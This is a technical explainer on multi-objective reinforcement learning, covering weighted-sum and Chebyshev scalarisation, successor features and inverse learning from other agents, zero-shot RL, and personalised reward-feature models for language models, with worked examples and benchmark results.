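Skalse and Abate count a reward as expressing a goal only if it ranks every pair of policies correctly, and their result depends on this requirement. If the reward only had to make the right policy optimal, a suitable reward would exist for any deterministic policy. They prefer the stricter test because learning algorithms seldom find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones. The stricter test seems right for robotics, but it is more than a designer needs in a small world like Deep Sea Treasure, where a computer can find the optimum. There, a large enough weight on the first objective selects the lexicographically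 best deterministic policy.

The theorem also assumes a fixed set of states. If the car's state included its running totals of speed and quiet, the designer could give it one reward at the end of each trip, equal to the smaller total. This would express the passenger's version of max-min, the expected utility, but it would require many more states. It wouldn't help with the commuter's version, because the coin-flip argument applies however much the state contains.

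Without the extra states, expected utility has the same problem even when there is only one objective. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such caution by applying a curved utility function to the total reward, and a Markovian reward cannot reproduce that curve.

### Linear against Chebyshev

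The best-known nonlinear alternative to a weighted sum is *Chebyshev scalarisation*. It starts from a *utopian point* z that is at least as good as the best known value on every objective, and measures how far an outcome f falls short of it:

score = largest of wᵢ × |zᵢ − fᵢ|

The route with the lowest score is selected. With z = (10, 10) and equal weights, routes A and C each score 4, and route B, at (5, 5), scores 2.5. B is selected whenever the weight on speed is between 0.385 and 0.615.

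Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé brought the Chebyshev function into reinforcement learning in 2013, in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They measured success by *hypervolume*, the area of outcomes worse than something the algorithm found, down to a fixed reference point. On Deep Sea Treasure, the linear version scored 762, exactly the area that the nearest and farthest treasures cover together. Chebyshev averaged 938, and the full front covers 1,155. In a second paper, *Hypervolume-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, the same researchers regularly found eight of the ten treasures with Chebyshev.

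In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (November 2025), Shah and Jeewa repeated the comparison with standardised code. They trained a separate agent for each of 11 evenly spaced weight settings and averaged the results over 10 trials. They also tested Pareto Q-learning, which uses no weights and learns many trade-offs in one run.

| Deep Sea Treasure | Outcomes found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
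| Linear | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| Full front | 10 | 801.84 |

Linear scalarisation found only the two ends of the front. No weights could have found the points between them on this map, although Shah and Jeewa stress how hard it is to choose weights that cover the front. At their discount factor of 0.9, the ends tie at a weight of 0.303 on treasure, so four of the 11 settings lead to the nearest treasure and seven to the farthest. The failure is hard to see in the hypervolumes, because these two ends already cover 97% of the area when the reference point is as far away as 50 steps.

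Pareto Q-learning missed only the treasure worth 24, which discounting removes from the Pareto front. That treasure is thirteen steps away, so its discounted value is 6.78, with a time penalty of 7.46. The treasure worth 16 is only nine steps away and is better on both counts, with a discounted value of 6.89 and a time penalty of 6.13. With this discount factor the front has nine outcomes, and Pareto Q-learning found them all.

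Chebyshev's result is more surprising, because the function can select outcomes that weighted sums cannot, and the number of treasures it found fell from eight in 2013 to three. The learning rule probably explains part of the weakness. At each step the agent applies the Chebyshev function to the totals it still expects to collect and ignores those it already has. Suppose a car has collected (0, 5) and can finish with either (5, 0) or (3, 3). With equal weights and z = (10, 10), the first option is better for the whole trip, because totals of (5, 5) fall short by at most 5 and totals of (3, 8) by up to 7. But the car considers only what remains, where the largest shortfalls are 10 and 7, so it picks the second. Linear scalarisation doesn't have this problem, because what the car has already collected adds the same amount to both options. Shah and Jeewa also saw both versions find outcomes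 during training and then lose them.

In their other experiment, linear scalarisation did better. An agent in the Four-Room world collects three kinds of shapes, each a separate objective, before reaching a goal. With 64 weight settings, linear scalarisation reached a hypervolume of 71.38 and Chebyshev reached 49. A table lists 12 outcomes for linear and nine for Chebyshev, while the text gives 14 and 11, but linear found more by either count. The linear agents concentrated on red circles, and the Chebyshev agents mostly balanced green triangles against blue squares. The true front is unknown, and there were too many states for Pareto Q-learning, so it is impossible to say how much either method missed. Still, the experiment shows that a function that can in principle select more outcomes may find fewer in practice when it is harder to learn with.

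Some newer methods don't use weights. In *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022), the user requests a target outcome instead, and a single network recovered all ten points of the Deep Sea Treasure front. One of the two comparison methods found only the front's two endpoints.

### One policy for every weight

Training a separate agent for each weight setting is wasteful, especially when many settings lead to the same behaviour. A *weight-conditioned* policy is a single network that takes the state and the weights as input, so a user can change the trade-off without retraining. Two papers from 2026 train such policies in different ways.

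Kubo and colleagues apply a smoothed version of the Chebyshev function to expected totals. If drivers can mix A and C in any proportion, a weighted sum selects C when the weight on speed is below 0.5 and A when it is above 0.5, and every mixture ties at exactly 0.5. The unsmoothed Chebyshev function with z = (10, 10) selects expected totals of (2 + 8w, 10 − 8w), which change steadily from C's totals to A's as w increases, passing through (4, 8) at w = 0.25 and (6, 6) at w = 0.5. Kubo and colleagues prove that their smoothed function behaves similarly in finite worlds. Every set of positive weights selects one Pareto-optimal point, small changes in the weights cause small changes in the point, and every point on the front is selected by some set of weights.

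Their algorithm solves this nonlinear problem through a series of linear ones. In each round, it calculates how much a small increase in each objective would improve the score at the current totals. It uses these values as temporary weights for a linear reward, then improves the policy slightly, with a penalty for moving too far from the previous policy. An objective that is lagging gets a larger weight in the next round.

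On eight benchmark tasks with discrete actions, the method had an average hypervolume rank of 1.75 out of six, compared with 4.25 for linear scalarisation. Its lead in expected utility was much smaller, with ranks of 3.12 and 3.88 and overlapping margins of error. The proofs cover only environments small enough for the algorithm to store a value for every state. Because the method works with expected totals, it would produce (6, 6) for the driver by alternating between A and C, which doesn't help the passenger who wants B.

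*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum but applies it later in the algorithm. An agent learns from *advantages*, estimates of how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. If an action has an advantage of 5 for speed and −4 for quiet, equal weights reduce these to a single advantage of 0.5. In the paper's experiments, combining advantages before computing the update removed 60% to 65% of the total size of the signals. The paper's method, D³PO, computes a separate update for each objective, limits the size of each update, and then combines them using the weights.

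Performance fell considerably when the researchers went back to adding early and left the rest of the method unchanged, which is evidence that adding early is a fault. Shrinkage alone isn't, since an action that gains 5 and loses 4 really is worth only 0.5 to a user with equal weights. With the same number of training steps for every method, D³PO had the highest hypervolume in all six continuous-control tasks. The margin ranged from 1.35 against 1.20 for a simulated hopping robot to 2.88 against 1.17 for a four-legged one.

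Ambadkar and colleagues state that D³PO can reach only the convex coverage set, so these gains come from better training within the limits of linear weights. The method also penalises the policy unless its behaviour changes in proportion to the change in weights. This stops the network from giving every user the same safe compromise, but it fits linear rewards less well, because the best behaviour under a linear reward often stays the same when the weights change. Before the roadworks, route B was best for every weight on speed from 0.375 to 0.625, and a policy that varied its route within that range would have served some of those drivers worse.

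## Learning shared features from agents with different goals

A weight-conditioned network has to train on many weight settings before it can serve a new user. An agent that already has a few policies can sometimes adapt to new weights without training, because changing w doesn't change the policies' feature totals. It can also take these policies from other agents it has watched, even if their goals are unspecified, and learn the features at the same time.

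### A middle option that both specialists avoid

*Successor features*, ψ(s, a), are a policy's feature totals counted from a given state and first action. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) traces the idea to a 1993 paper by Dayan. Barreto and colleagues used successor features to carry over what an agent learned on old tasks to new ones, with a rule called *generalised policy improvement*. For each available action, the agent works out the value w·ψ under every stored policy and keeps the highest. It then takes the action with the highest result:

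chosen action = the a that maximises maxᵢ w·ψᵢ(s, a)

Suppose an agent chooses once whether to go left, go right or stay in the middle. A specialist that cares only about the first feature always goes left, and one that cares only about the second always goes right.

| Action | Features | Value at weights (1, 0) | Value at weights (0, 1) | Value at weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (4, 0) | **4** | 0 | 2 |
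| Right | (0, 4) | 0 | **4** | 2 |
| Middle | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | **3** |

Under equal weights, copying either specialist yields 2. Successor features also cover actions a policy never takes, so both specialists' successor features include (3, 3) for the middle. The middle yields 3 under these weights, so the rule picks it, although neither specialist would.

*Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* applies a narrower version of the rule to people in a one-step task. This version compares only the solutions that were best in training, so here it would choose between left and right and ignore the middle. The researchers use this restriction to distinguish people who reuse old solutions from people who evaluate every option afresh.

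When a task has several steps, the rule guarantees a policy at least as good as every stored one. The new policy is often better, because the agent can follow a different specialist in each state. But the agent can still miss the best plan. Suppose the middle now leads to a second choice between (3.5, 0), (0, 3.5) and (3, 3). The specialists would take (3.5, 0) and (0, 3.5) there, so those are their stored totals for the middle. Under equal weights each total is worth 1.75, so the agent goes left or right for 2, even though going to the middle and then choosing (3, 3) would give it 3. The agent misses this plan because it only considers taking one new action and then following an old policy, and the plan needs two new actions in a row.

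In *Fast reinforcement learning with generalized policy updates* (2020), Barreto, Hou and colleagues present the approach as divide and conquer, splitting a hard problem into tasks that each have their own reward and then combining the solutions. Their post about the work, *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (2020), compares an agent without this approach to a cook who has to relearn chopping, peeling and stirring for every recipe.

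### Features from other agents' choices

Earlier work on successor features relied on knowing the features or the rewards. *PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle et al., 2021) removed this requirement. In its method, ΨΦ-learning, a learner observes the states and actions of other agents in its own environment. It knows which agent produced each trajectory, but not the agents' goals or how competent they are. A self-driving car among human drivers is in roughly this position.

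The method assumes that all agents share the features φ, while each agent k has its own weights w_k and its own successor features ψ_k. Neural networks represent φ and ψ. Training fits them to the demonstrations by reducing two measures of error, called losses.

The *cloning loss* is the negative average log probability of the actions the agent took, assuming that agent k picks each action with probability proportional to exp(w_k·ψ_k(s, a)). Under this model, the specialist with weights (1, 0) goes left 72% of the time, stays in the middle 27% and goes right 1%. An observer can infer from these frequencies that left is worth 1 more than the middle to this agent and 4 more than right. The other specialist's frequencies are the same with left and right swapped. An observer who has watched both can therefore work out that the middle is best under equal weights, even though neither agent prefers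 it. The observer could not infer this if each specialist always took its favourite action.

The *inverse temporal-difference loss* finds the features. Successor features obey a version of the Bellman equation, in which the total from now on equals the feature now plus the discounted total from the next step. In standard temporal-difference learning, the features are known and the algorithm adjusts ψ until the equation holds. Filos and colleagues run this in reverse. The cloning loss has already shaped ψ, so they adjust φ to fit it, by reducing

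‖ψ_k(s, a) − φ(s, a) − γψ_k(s′, a′)‖

where s′ and a′ are the agent's next state and action. Suppose an agent takes three steps to a red coin, the episode then ends, and γ is 0.9. Its successor features for red coins at those steps are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Subtracting 0.9 times the next value from each gives 0, 0 and 1, so the feature is present only at the step that collects the coin.

Training alternates between the two losses. It also penalises the sum of the absolute values of each agent's weights, which pushes many of them to zero. The penalty made the method less sensitive to the number of features the engineer allows, but otherwise hardly changed its performance. If there is only one agent and its weight is 1, ψ is its value function, φ is its reward, and the procedure is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

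Filos and colleagues prove that if both losses are at their minimum, w_k·φ equals agent k's true reward divided by the agent's noise level, plus a shaping term. The shaping term appears because the cloning loss depends only on differences between the values of actions in the same state, so adding the same number to all of those values leaves the action probabilities unchanged. The proof treats the agents one at a time and assumes that one set of features can fit them all. This assumption fails when there are too few features, and in the experiments performance dropped when the researchers reduced φ to very few features.

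### The learner's own reward as an anchor

The learner also has its own task and receives a reward at each step. An additional loss compares this reward with the prediction w_own·φ, using the same φ that explains the other agents. Choices alone do not determine the scale of the reward or the shaping terms. The learner observes its own reward directly, so this loss ties at least one weighted sum of the features to observed values.

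The learner then acts by generalised policy improvement, using the successor features of its own policy and those of the agents it has observed. Choosing the largest of many uncertain estimates tends to favour ones that are too high, so the method keeps two estimates of each set of successor features and uses the more pessimistic one. If the other agents' policies are useless for the task, the learner can rely on its own policy, which improves through normal reinforcement learning.

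The anchor also improves predictions of other cars' actions. Filos and colleagues measured how often the method predicted the next action of other cars at a roundabout, on trajectories it hadn't trained on. Accuracy was a little over 80% both for plain behavioural cloning, which learns actions directly from states, and for the method trained with only the two demonstration losses. It rose to about 95% when the learner's own driving also shaped the features.

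### The distance to the nearest known goal

How well can borrowed policies serve a new goal? Barreto and colleagues had bounded the loss from generalised policy improvement, and Filos and colleagues extended the bound to features and successor features that contain errors. If w′ is the new goal and w_j the closest of the known ones, then the shortfall from the best possible value is at most

2/(1 − γ) × [ φ_max‖w′ − w_j‖ + 2δ_r + ‖w′‖δ_ψ + δ_r/(1 − γ) ]

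where φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector, δ_r the largest error in the rewards and δ_ψ the error in the successor features. Take γ = 0.9, with φ_max and the length of w′ both equal to 1, so that every value lies between −10 and 10. With perfect estimates and a known goal at a distance of 0.1, the learner loses at most 2. At a distance of 1 the bound is 20, the entire range. An error of 0.01 in the rewards adds 2.4.

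The bound is very loose. In the one-step example, the equal weights are 0.71 away from either specialist's, and the longest feature vector has a length of 4.24. With γ = 0, the bound on the loss is 6, while the actual loss is zero. The bound depends only on the nearest goal, so adding a second demonstrator with knowledge the first lacks doesn't change it. It also treats weights of (1, 0) and (2, 0) as different goals, although the same policies are best for both.

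The bound provides little assurance for the experiments. The fruit game uses a discount factor of 0.999, which makes the multiplier 2,000, and the highway tasks use 1, for which the formula is undefined. The bound is more useful for explaining that a varied set of demonstrators helps because a new goal is more likely to be close to one of theirs.

### Highways, roundabouts, coins and fruit

The highway experiments put the learner in a traffic simulator, where it observes the five nearest cars. Filos and colleagues compared ΨΦ-learning with imitation methods and with deep Q-learning, which learns only from its own reward. When all the cars had the same goal as the learner, imitation learned fastest and ΨΦ-learning was nearly as fast. When the other cars stood still, their behavior was no use to imitate and the imitation methods did badly, while ΨΦ-learning did about as well as deep Q-learning.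 When the other cars differed in target speed, preferred lane and following distance, ΨΦ-learning clearly beat every alternative.

It also performed best in FruitBot, a video game that the agent sees only as pixels. The learner watched one player that collected fruit and other objects, one that avoided the fruit, and one that acted at random.

Each result comes from only three runs, too few to establish small differences. The large gaps on the mixed highway are probably real, since the researchers plotted the individual runs as well as the averages. The highway demonstrators followed scripted, near-optimal policies, so their driving was more consistent than that of humans.

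The researchers tested reward inference using only the two demonstration losses. They trained a new agent on each inferred reward and scored it under the true reward. A score of 1 means the agent performed as well as one trained on the true reward. GAIL, an established alternative, also infers a reward, by training a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. Behavioural cloning and SQIL learn policies directly.

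| Method | Roundabout | Coins | FruitBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.81 | 0.69 | **0.37** |
| SQIL | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| GAIL | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Inverse temporal difference | **0.92** | **0.77** | 0.35 |

The roundabout result is convincing, with a standard error of only 0.01. The lead over GAIL on the coin task is about as large as its standard error. On FruitBot, the method did no better than simple behavioural cloning, and every method reached little more than a third of the achievable score. These scores also measure behaviour under the inferred reward, so they can't show that the reward is right.

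### One episode with a new goal

In the coin world, a small grid with coins in three colours, the demonstrators collected either red or green coins. Filos and colleagues then gave the learner goals that combined the two colours in new ways, with a maximum score of 1.

| New goal | SQIL, 0 or 1 episodes | ΨΦ-learning, 0 episodes | ΨΦ-learning, 1 episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect red and green | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
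| Collect red, avoid green | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Collect green, avoid red | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Avoid red and green | −1.0 | −0.4 | 1.0 |

The results in the middle column are expected, because before the first episode the learner has no reward from the new task and cannot find the new weights. One episode is enough because the model has only four features. Each step gives an equation, reward = w·φ, and least squares solves these equations for the four unknown weights. SQIL, which has no such weights to solve for, needed 100 episodes to reach the same scores.

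The bound is far too loose to explain this success. The demonstrators' weights on (red, green) are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the weights for avoiding both colours are (−1, −1), a distance of 2.24 from either demonstrator's. With γ = 0.9 and features of length 1, the bound allows a loss of up to 45.

### Why single weights lose their meaning

When an engineer writes down a feature for speed, its weight at least refers to speed. Learned features offer no such guarantee. Let A be any invertible matrix with one row and column per feature. Replace φ by Aφ, and each agent's weights w by (Aᵀ)⁻¹w, where Aᵀ is the transpose of A. Then

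((Aᵀ)⁻¹w)·(Aφ) = w·φ

so every agent's reward is the same as before. The successor features become Aψ, and all values, choices and predictions stay the same too. No amount of behaviour or reward data can determine which version is right.

Suppose two drivers care about speed and quiet, and a network learns speed and the sum of speed and quiet as its two features.

| | Weights on (speed, quiet) | Weights on (speed, speed + quiet) |
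|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.4) |
| Driver 2 | (0.4, 0.6) | (−0.2, 0.6) |

Driver 2 likes speed but now has a negative weight on it. The speed feature is the same in both columns, but its weight changed because the other feature now includes some speed. So you can't tell what an agent wants from the size or sign of a single weight, and an agent with zero weight on a feature isn't necessarily indifferent to it. Recombining the features can change the weights much more than changing their overall scale, which preserves their ratios and signs.

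Every such change preserves the reward of each state, the span of the features and the ranking of policies. It also preserves whether two agents have identical weights, and whether one agent's weights are the average of two others'. But it can change the distances between weights. In the original features, a new goal of (0.5, 0.5) is closer to (0.8, 0.2) than to (0.9, 0.9), at 0.42 against 0.57. In the new features the distances are 0.67 and 0.40, so the nearest known goal has changed. The transfer bound holds for both sets of features because φ_max changes too, but its size depends on which set the network happened to learn. Groups of agents based on the distance between their learned weights can also depend on which set it learned.

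The penalty on the weights favours features that can express each agent's reward with few nonzero weights. For example, two specialists with weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a total penalty of 2. If the second feature is replaced by the sum of both, their weights become (1, 0) and (−1, 1), and the total penalty rises to 3. In the coin world, the learned features did respond mainly to single colours, with one for red, one for green and two for yellow. The reward for a yellow coin can be divided between the weights of the two yellow features in any proportion.

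Those features are probably tidy largely because each demonstrator pursued only one colour. If every driver on a road mixed speed and quiet in one of the two proportions in the table, the penalty would favour those two mixtures as features, because each driver would need only one weight. An engineer who wants to know what a learned weight means should examine the rewards that w·φ gives to particular states, since these don't depend on A.

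### Other ways to share features

ΨΦ-learning depends on knowing which agent produced each trajectory. Each agent has its own successor features, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of agents. Filos and colleagues leave out strategic settings, where an agent has to reason about how others will respond to it. For example, a driver may force a merge because others will brake. That driver's feature totals depend on the others' reactions, and they may be wrong for a car that other drivers treat differently.

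*Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) starts from tasks with known rewards. Its method, BASIS, trains an agent on several tasks in a simulator and learns features that predict the rewards of all of them, along with one set of successor features shared across the tasks. To learn from a demonstrator with a new goal, BASIS keeps the reward features, starts with the average of the weights from the training tasks, and adjusts the weights and successor features to fit the demonstrations. Training in a simulator is easier than collecting many demonstrations from people.

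In one test, BASIS practised picking one type of fruit at a time, then watched an expert who picked 80% red and 20% orange. In this test and two driving simulators, it beat three alternatives with less than a third of their demonstrations, averaged over ten runs. Removing either the practice or the successor features made it worse. But after 10,000 fruit demonstrations, its policy still earned 15 less than the expert, who earned 40. Abdulhai and colleagues point out that someone has to design practice tasks relevant to the demonstrator. If no practice task rewards a feature, training does little to make BASIS learn it, so engineers still partly choose the features through their choice of tasks.

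Shah and colleagues don't need to know which agent produced each path, but they return to hand-written features. Their grid has one 0-or-1 feature for each type of terrain, and water that no agent can cross. The method receives 20 shuffled paths, ten from an agent that prefers grass and ten from one that prefers rock. It alternates between estimating which agent produced each path and refitting both agents' weights. If a path has probability 0.03 under one agent's weights and 0.01 under the other's, and both agents are equally common, the path counts 75% towards the first agent. The method also marks an unvisited square as forbidden if banning it makes the observed paths sufficiently more probable.

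The learned weights correctly showed each expert's favourite terrain. The method identified the water as a constraint, but also included some harmless squares that neither expert had any reason to visit. Its mean squared error on the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single type of expert. Separate weights contributed little to this improvement. Over 50 repetitions, the error was 0.023 with two weight vectors and 0.027 with one vector shared by all experts. Using two vectors made the average path only about 3% more probable. The user must also specify the number of expert types in advance.

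*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns both the features and the groups of agents. Each feature represents a human value, such as safety or comfort. The method assumes that people largely agree on what each value means but differ in how much they care about it. Agents compare pairs of trajectories on each value, for example by choosing the safer one, and also choose which they prefer overall. From these comparisons, the method learns one shared feature per value and a weight vector for each group.

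Asking about each feature separately removes most of the linear-map ambiguity. If the network replaced safety with the sum of safety and comfort, it would give wrong answers about which trajectory is safer. The main remaining ambiguity is the scale of each feature, so a weight of 0.5 on the safety feature does apply to safety, but its size depends on the feature's units.

The tests used simulated agents and ten runs. In a firefighting task with 15 agents and five sets of weights, the method usually found four groups, and the group weights agreed with 96.8% of the agents' overall comparisons. In a driving task with 28 agents and 14 sets of weights, it found four to six groups, whose weights agreed with 90.8% of the overall comparisons. The learned comfort feature matched only 75% of the comparisons about comfort, so the weights on comfort are hard to interpret, even though the groups predict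 overall preferences well.

### Policies for rewards nobody has written yet

In *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, a system trains before it is given any reward, and must then produce a good policy as soon as it is given one. Much of this work still treats the reward as a weighted sum of features. One network takes the weights as an input, as the multi-objective policies do, and outputs the successor features of the policy for those weights. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes scoring a sample of states with the new reward, finding the weights by linear regression on the features, and giving them to the network. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) notes that, if training has succeeded, the resulting policy is optimal for any reward in the span of the features.

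A popular version, the *forward–backward representation*, also learns the features. It starts from the *successor measure* M(s, a, s′), the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ after taking action a in state s. The value of a reward r is the sum of M(s, a, s′)r(s′) over all states s′. This is again a weighted sum, with one 0-or-1 feature per state and the rewards themselves as weights. Since a large world has too many states for that, two networks approximate the measure by a short product:

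M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a)·B(s′) × ρ(s′)

Here ρ(s′) is the share of state s′ in the training data, and F also depends on the policy. Multiplying by r(s′) and summing gives

value ≈ F(s, a)·z, with z = the average of r(s′)B(s′) over the data

So B supplies the features, F serves as the successor features, and z is a short list of numbers representing the goal. The agent takes the action with the highest F·z. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) notes that computing z requires no further interaction with the environment.

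*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that this method can in theory represent any reward, unlike methods with features chosen in advance. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it functionally identical to successor features of the same size. Both are right, because the theoretical claim requires z to be long enough. The span of the learned features depends on the data, but the length of z still limits it. In a world with 1,000 states, a z with 1,000 entries can distinguish all rewards. If z has 50 entries, at least 950 independent changes to the reward leave z, and therefore the agent's behavior, unchanged.

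The linear-map ambiguity also appears here. The z computed by averaging generally differs from the weights found by linear regression. It equals those weights multiplied by the average of BBᵀ, and both describe the same reward within the span.

Some methods search the learned policies instead of relying on a single calculation of z. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) does this after the reward arrives, looking for a policy that does better than the initial choice. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) addresses goals that no linear reward can express, such as the max-min goal in the driving example. Such a goal may require a random mixture of routes, so the method rewards randomness during training to learn stochastic policies too, then searches for the policy that best serves the goal. In theory it can recover every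 stochastic policy, but only if z is infinitely long.

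## Language-model rewards fitted to individual users

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to explain why a single reward for everybody must disappoint many people. Suppose 51% of people prefer the first of two answers to a subjective question and 49% prefer the second. If a language model always gives the first answer, 49% of people get the answer they like less every time. If it gives each answer as often as people prefer it, everyone gets the answer they like less about half the time.

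The problem arises in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a standard way to train language models. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a *reward model* learns from their choices how to score responses, and the language model then learns to produce responses with high scores. The reward model is usually a neural network fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula, and it pools the comparisons regardless of who made them.

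A system that knows who is asking can match people's choices more often than one that gives everyone the same answer. If each person picks their favoured answer 90% of the time, always giving the first answer matches people's choices 50.8% of the time, while giving each person their favoured answer matches them 90% of the time. The advantage disappears if everyone has the same favourite.

### Shared features and personal weights

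Training a separate reward model for each person takes too many comparisons. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found that such a model needed more than 500 comparisons from one simulated user to reach its full performance. Barreto and colleagues instead propose a *reward-feature model*, in which the reward that user h gives to response y after prompt x is

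r_h(x, y) = w_h·φ(x, y)

All users share φ, a neural network with about two billion parameters, and each user has a separate w_h, typically a list of 32 numbers. ΨΦ-learning also shares features across agents and gives each agent its own weights. But here the model treats a whole response as a single choice, so it doesn't need successor features.

The training data are ordinary comparisons, each labelled with an anonymous number for the rater who made it. If rater h prefers y to y′, the loss is

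loss = −log σ( w_h·(φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)) )

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The paper's printed version leaves out σ. This must be a slip, because the weighted difference can be negative, and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined.

Suppose y scores 0.5 higher than y′ on the first feature and 0.2 lower on the second. For a rater with weights (2, 1), the weighted difference is 0.8, so the model gives the choice of y a probability of 69% and the loss is 0.37. With weights of (−2, 1), the probability would be 23% and the loss 1.46. Training adjusts the network and all the raters' weights together to reduce the average loss.

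For a new user, the network stays fixed and only w is learned. This is ordinary logistic regression, which the user's own device could solve.

### More raters or more comparisons

Barreto and colleagues also ask how many raters the training data should include. They consider m raters who each make n comparisons. Let L be a model's average loss over the whole population and L_S its average loss on the training data, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ,

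|L − L_S| ≤ 1/(3m) × [ g + √( g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between) ) ], with g = ln(2/δ)

V_within measures how much the loss varies across a single user's comparisons, averaged over users. V_between measures how much the average loss varies from user to user.

Only V_within is divided by n, so that term shrinks toward zero as each rater makes more comparisons. V_between does not change, and only adding raters can reduce its effect. Opinion polls have the same limitation, since asking the same 100 people more questions tells you little about everybody else. The table shows the bound for V_within = 0.05, V_between = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

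| Raters | Comparisons each | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.274 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.048 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.022 |

For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a newly drawn rater. One comparison per rater is too few for a reward-feature model, because it can't determine 32 weights. To apply the bound to new users, Barreto and colleagues treat the fitting of w as part of the model, so each rater has to supply extra comparisons for this fitting.

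The formula also applies only to a model chosen before seeing the data. For a model selected by training, the guarantee includes a term for the number of meaningfully different models that training could have selected. The paper's general estimate of that term grows with the product of the numbers of users, possible prompts and possible response pairs. For text of up to 1,525 tokens (words or pieces of words), this product is astronomically large. The theory therefore gives a good reason to recruit more raters, but it doesn't predict how accurate a real reward model will be.

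The same analysis supports using a single reward when people agree. In that case, personal weights do not change the best achievable loss, but choosing from a larger set of models generally requires more data.

### Thirteen hidden tastes

To test the model, Barreto and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with pairs of responses. Their version had 60,829 training examples and 985 test examples. They replaced the original preferences with those of simulated users, whose preferences they based on 13 measurable features of a response. These included its length, its shares of vowels and adverbs, and the share of its words that are synonyms of words in the prompt.

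Each simulated user either likes or dislikes each of 13 features, with a weight of +1 or −1, which allows 2¹³ = 8,192 possible users. In the standard setting, a user likes each feature with probability 0.7. The model is trained on the choices of 60 such users and tested on 500 others. It is not given the 13 features and has to learn 32 of its own.

After one comparison from a new user, the model predicted that user's other choices with 54.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 58.9% after five comparisons, 70.5% after ten, 76.6% after 30 and 79.0% after 90. The alternatives were less accurate than the model after ten comparisons.

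| Method | Accuracy with ten comparisons |
|---|---|
| Shared reward, no adaptation | 62.6% |
| Shared reward, last layer refitted for each user | 62.9% |
| Small non-linear network, three hidden layers | 55.4% |
| Small non-linear network, five hidden layers | 52.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro or GPT-4o, with the comparisons in the prompt | About 50% |
| Reward-feature model | **70.5%** |

For a user who has made only five comparisons, the shared reward does better (62.6%) than personal weights (58.9%). Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to improve the predictions, although they can distinguish at most 1,024 users and so can't identify one of 8,192 exactly.

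Refitting the last layer of the shared reward for each user hardly helped. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without distinguishing raters don't capture how the raters differ. That is plausible, but this baseline also required fitting 1,024 weights per user instead of 32, which is much harder with ten comparisons.

The two large language models were released in 2024, so their failure is weak evidence about newer ones. The prompt also made success unlikely. It asked for an impartial judgement of quality, as objective as possible, and presented the user's earlier choices as examples of the task, without mentioning that they came from one person with particular tastes. A model that followed these instructions would have no reason to reward vowels. When the researchers instead simulated a user who cared only about helpfulness, Gemini reached 63.4% without examples and 62.0%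 with ten, apparently applying its own standard of helpfulness both times.

The shared reward lost accuracy as the probability that a user liked each feature approached one half, where users disagree most, while the reward-feature model lost almost none if it had at least 32 features. Both were more accurate when users were more alike, as the theory predicts.

### Simulated users and their stand-ins

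Each of these users has a reward constructed as a weighted sum of the same 13 features, so the experiment doesn't test whether users' rewards are linear in shared features. The users also never contradict themselves, so a perfect model could reach 100% accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that a network can recover much of a linear structure from comparisons alone, but not that people's preferences have such a structure.

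A second set of experiments uses existing reward models in place of people, which avoids the built-in linearity. Barreto and colleagues took eight public reward models for UltraFeedback and ten for PersonalLLM, another collection of prompts and responses. They trained on all but one and treated the one left out as a new user with 50 comparisons. In most cases the reward-feature model matched or significantly beat both the shared reward and the version with a refitted last layer.

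The reward models that stood in for users had each been trained on many people's pooled choices, so they agreed with one another much more than individuals would. To compensate, the researchers dropped every example on which two or fewer models disagreed with the majority. They conjecture that the advantage would be larger with real users. It could also be smaller, because people answer less consistently than a fixed model, which makes their weights harder to estimate.

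*Variational preference learning*, which Poddar and colleagues published in 2024, is a non-linear alternative. One network compresses a user's past comparisons into a short vector, and a second network computes the reward from that vector and a response. Adding a user requires running the first network but no fitting. On four simulated raters included in both methods' training data, the reward-feature model reached 61.61% accuracy and the variational method 61.49%. The two protocols differed slightly and the test included no new users, so the result shows only that the simpler reward-feature model was about as accurate on raters from the training data.

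### Better starting values and better questions

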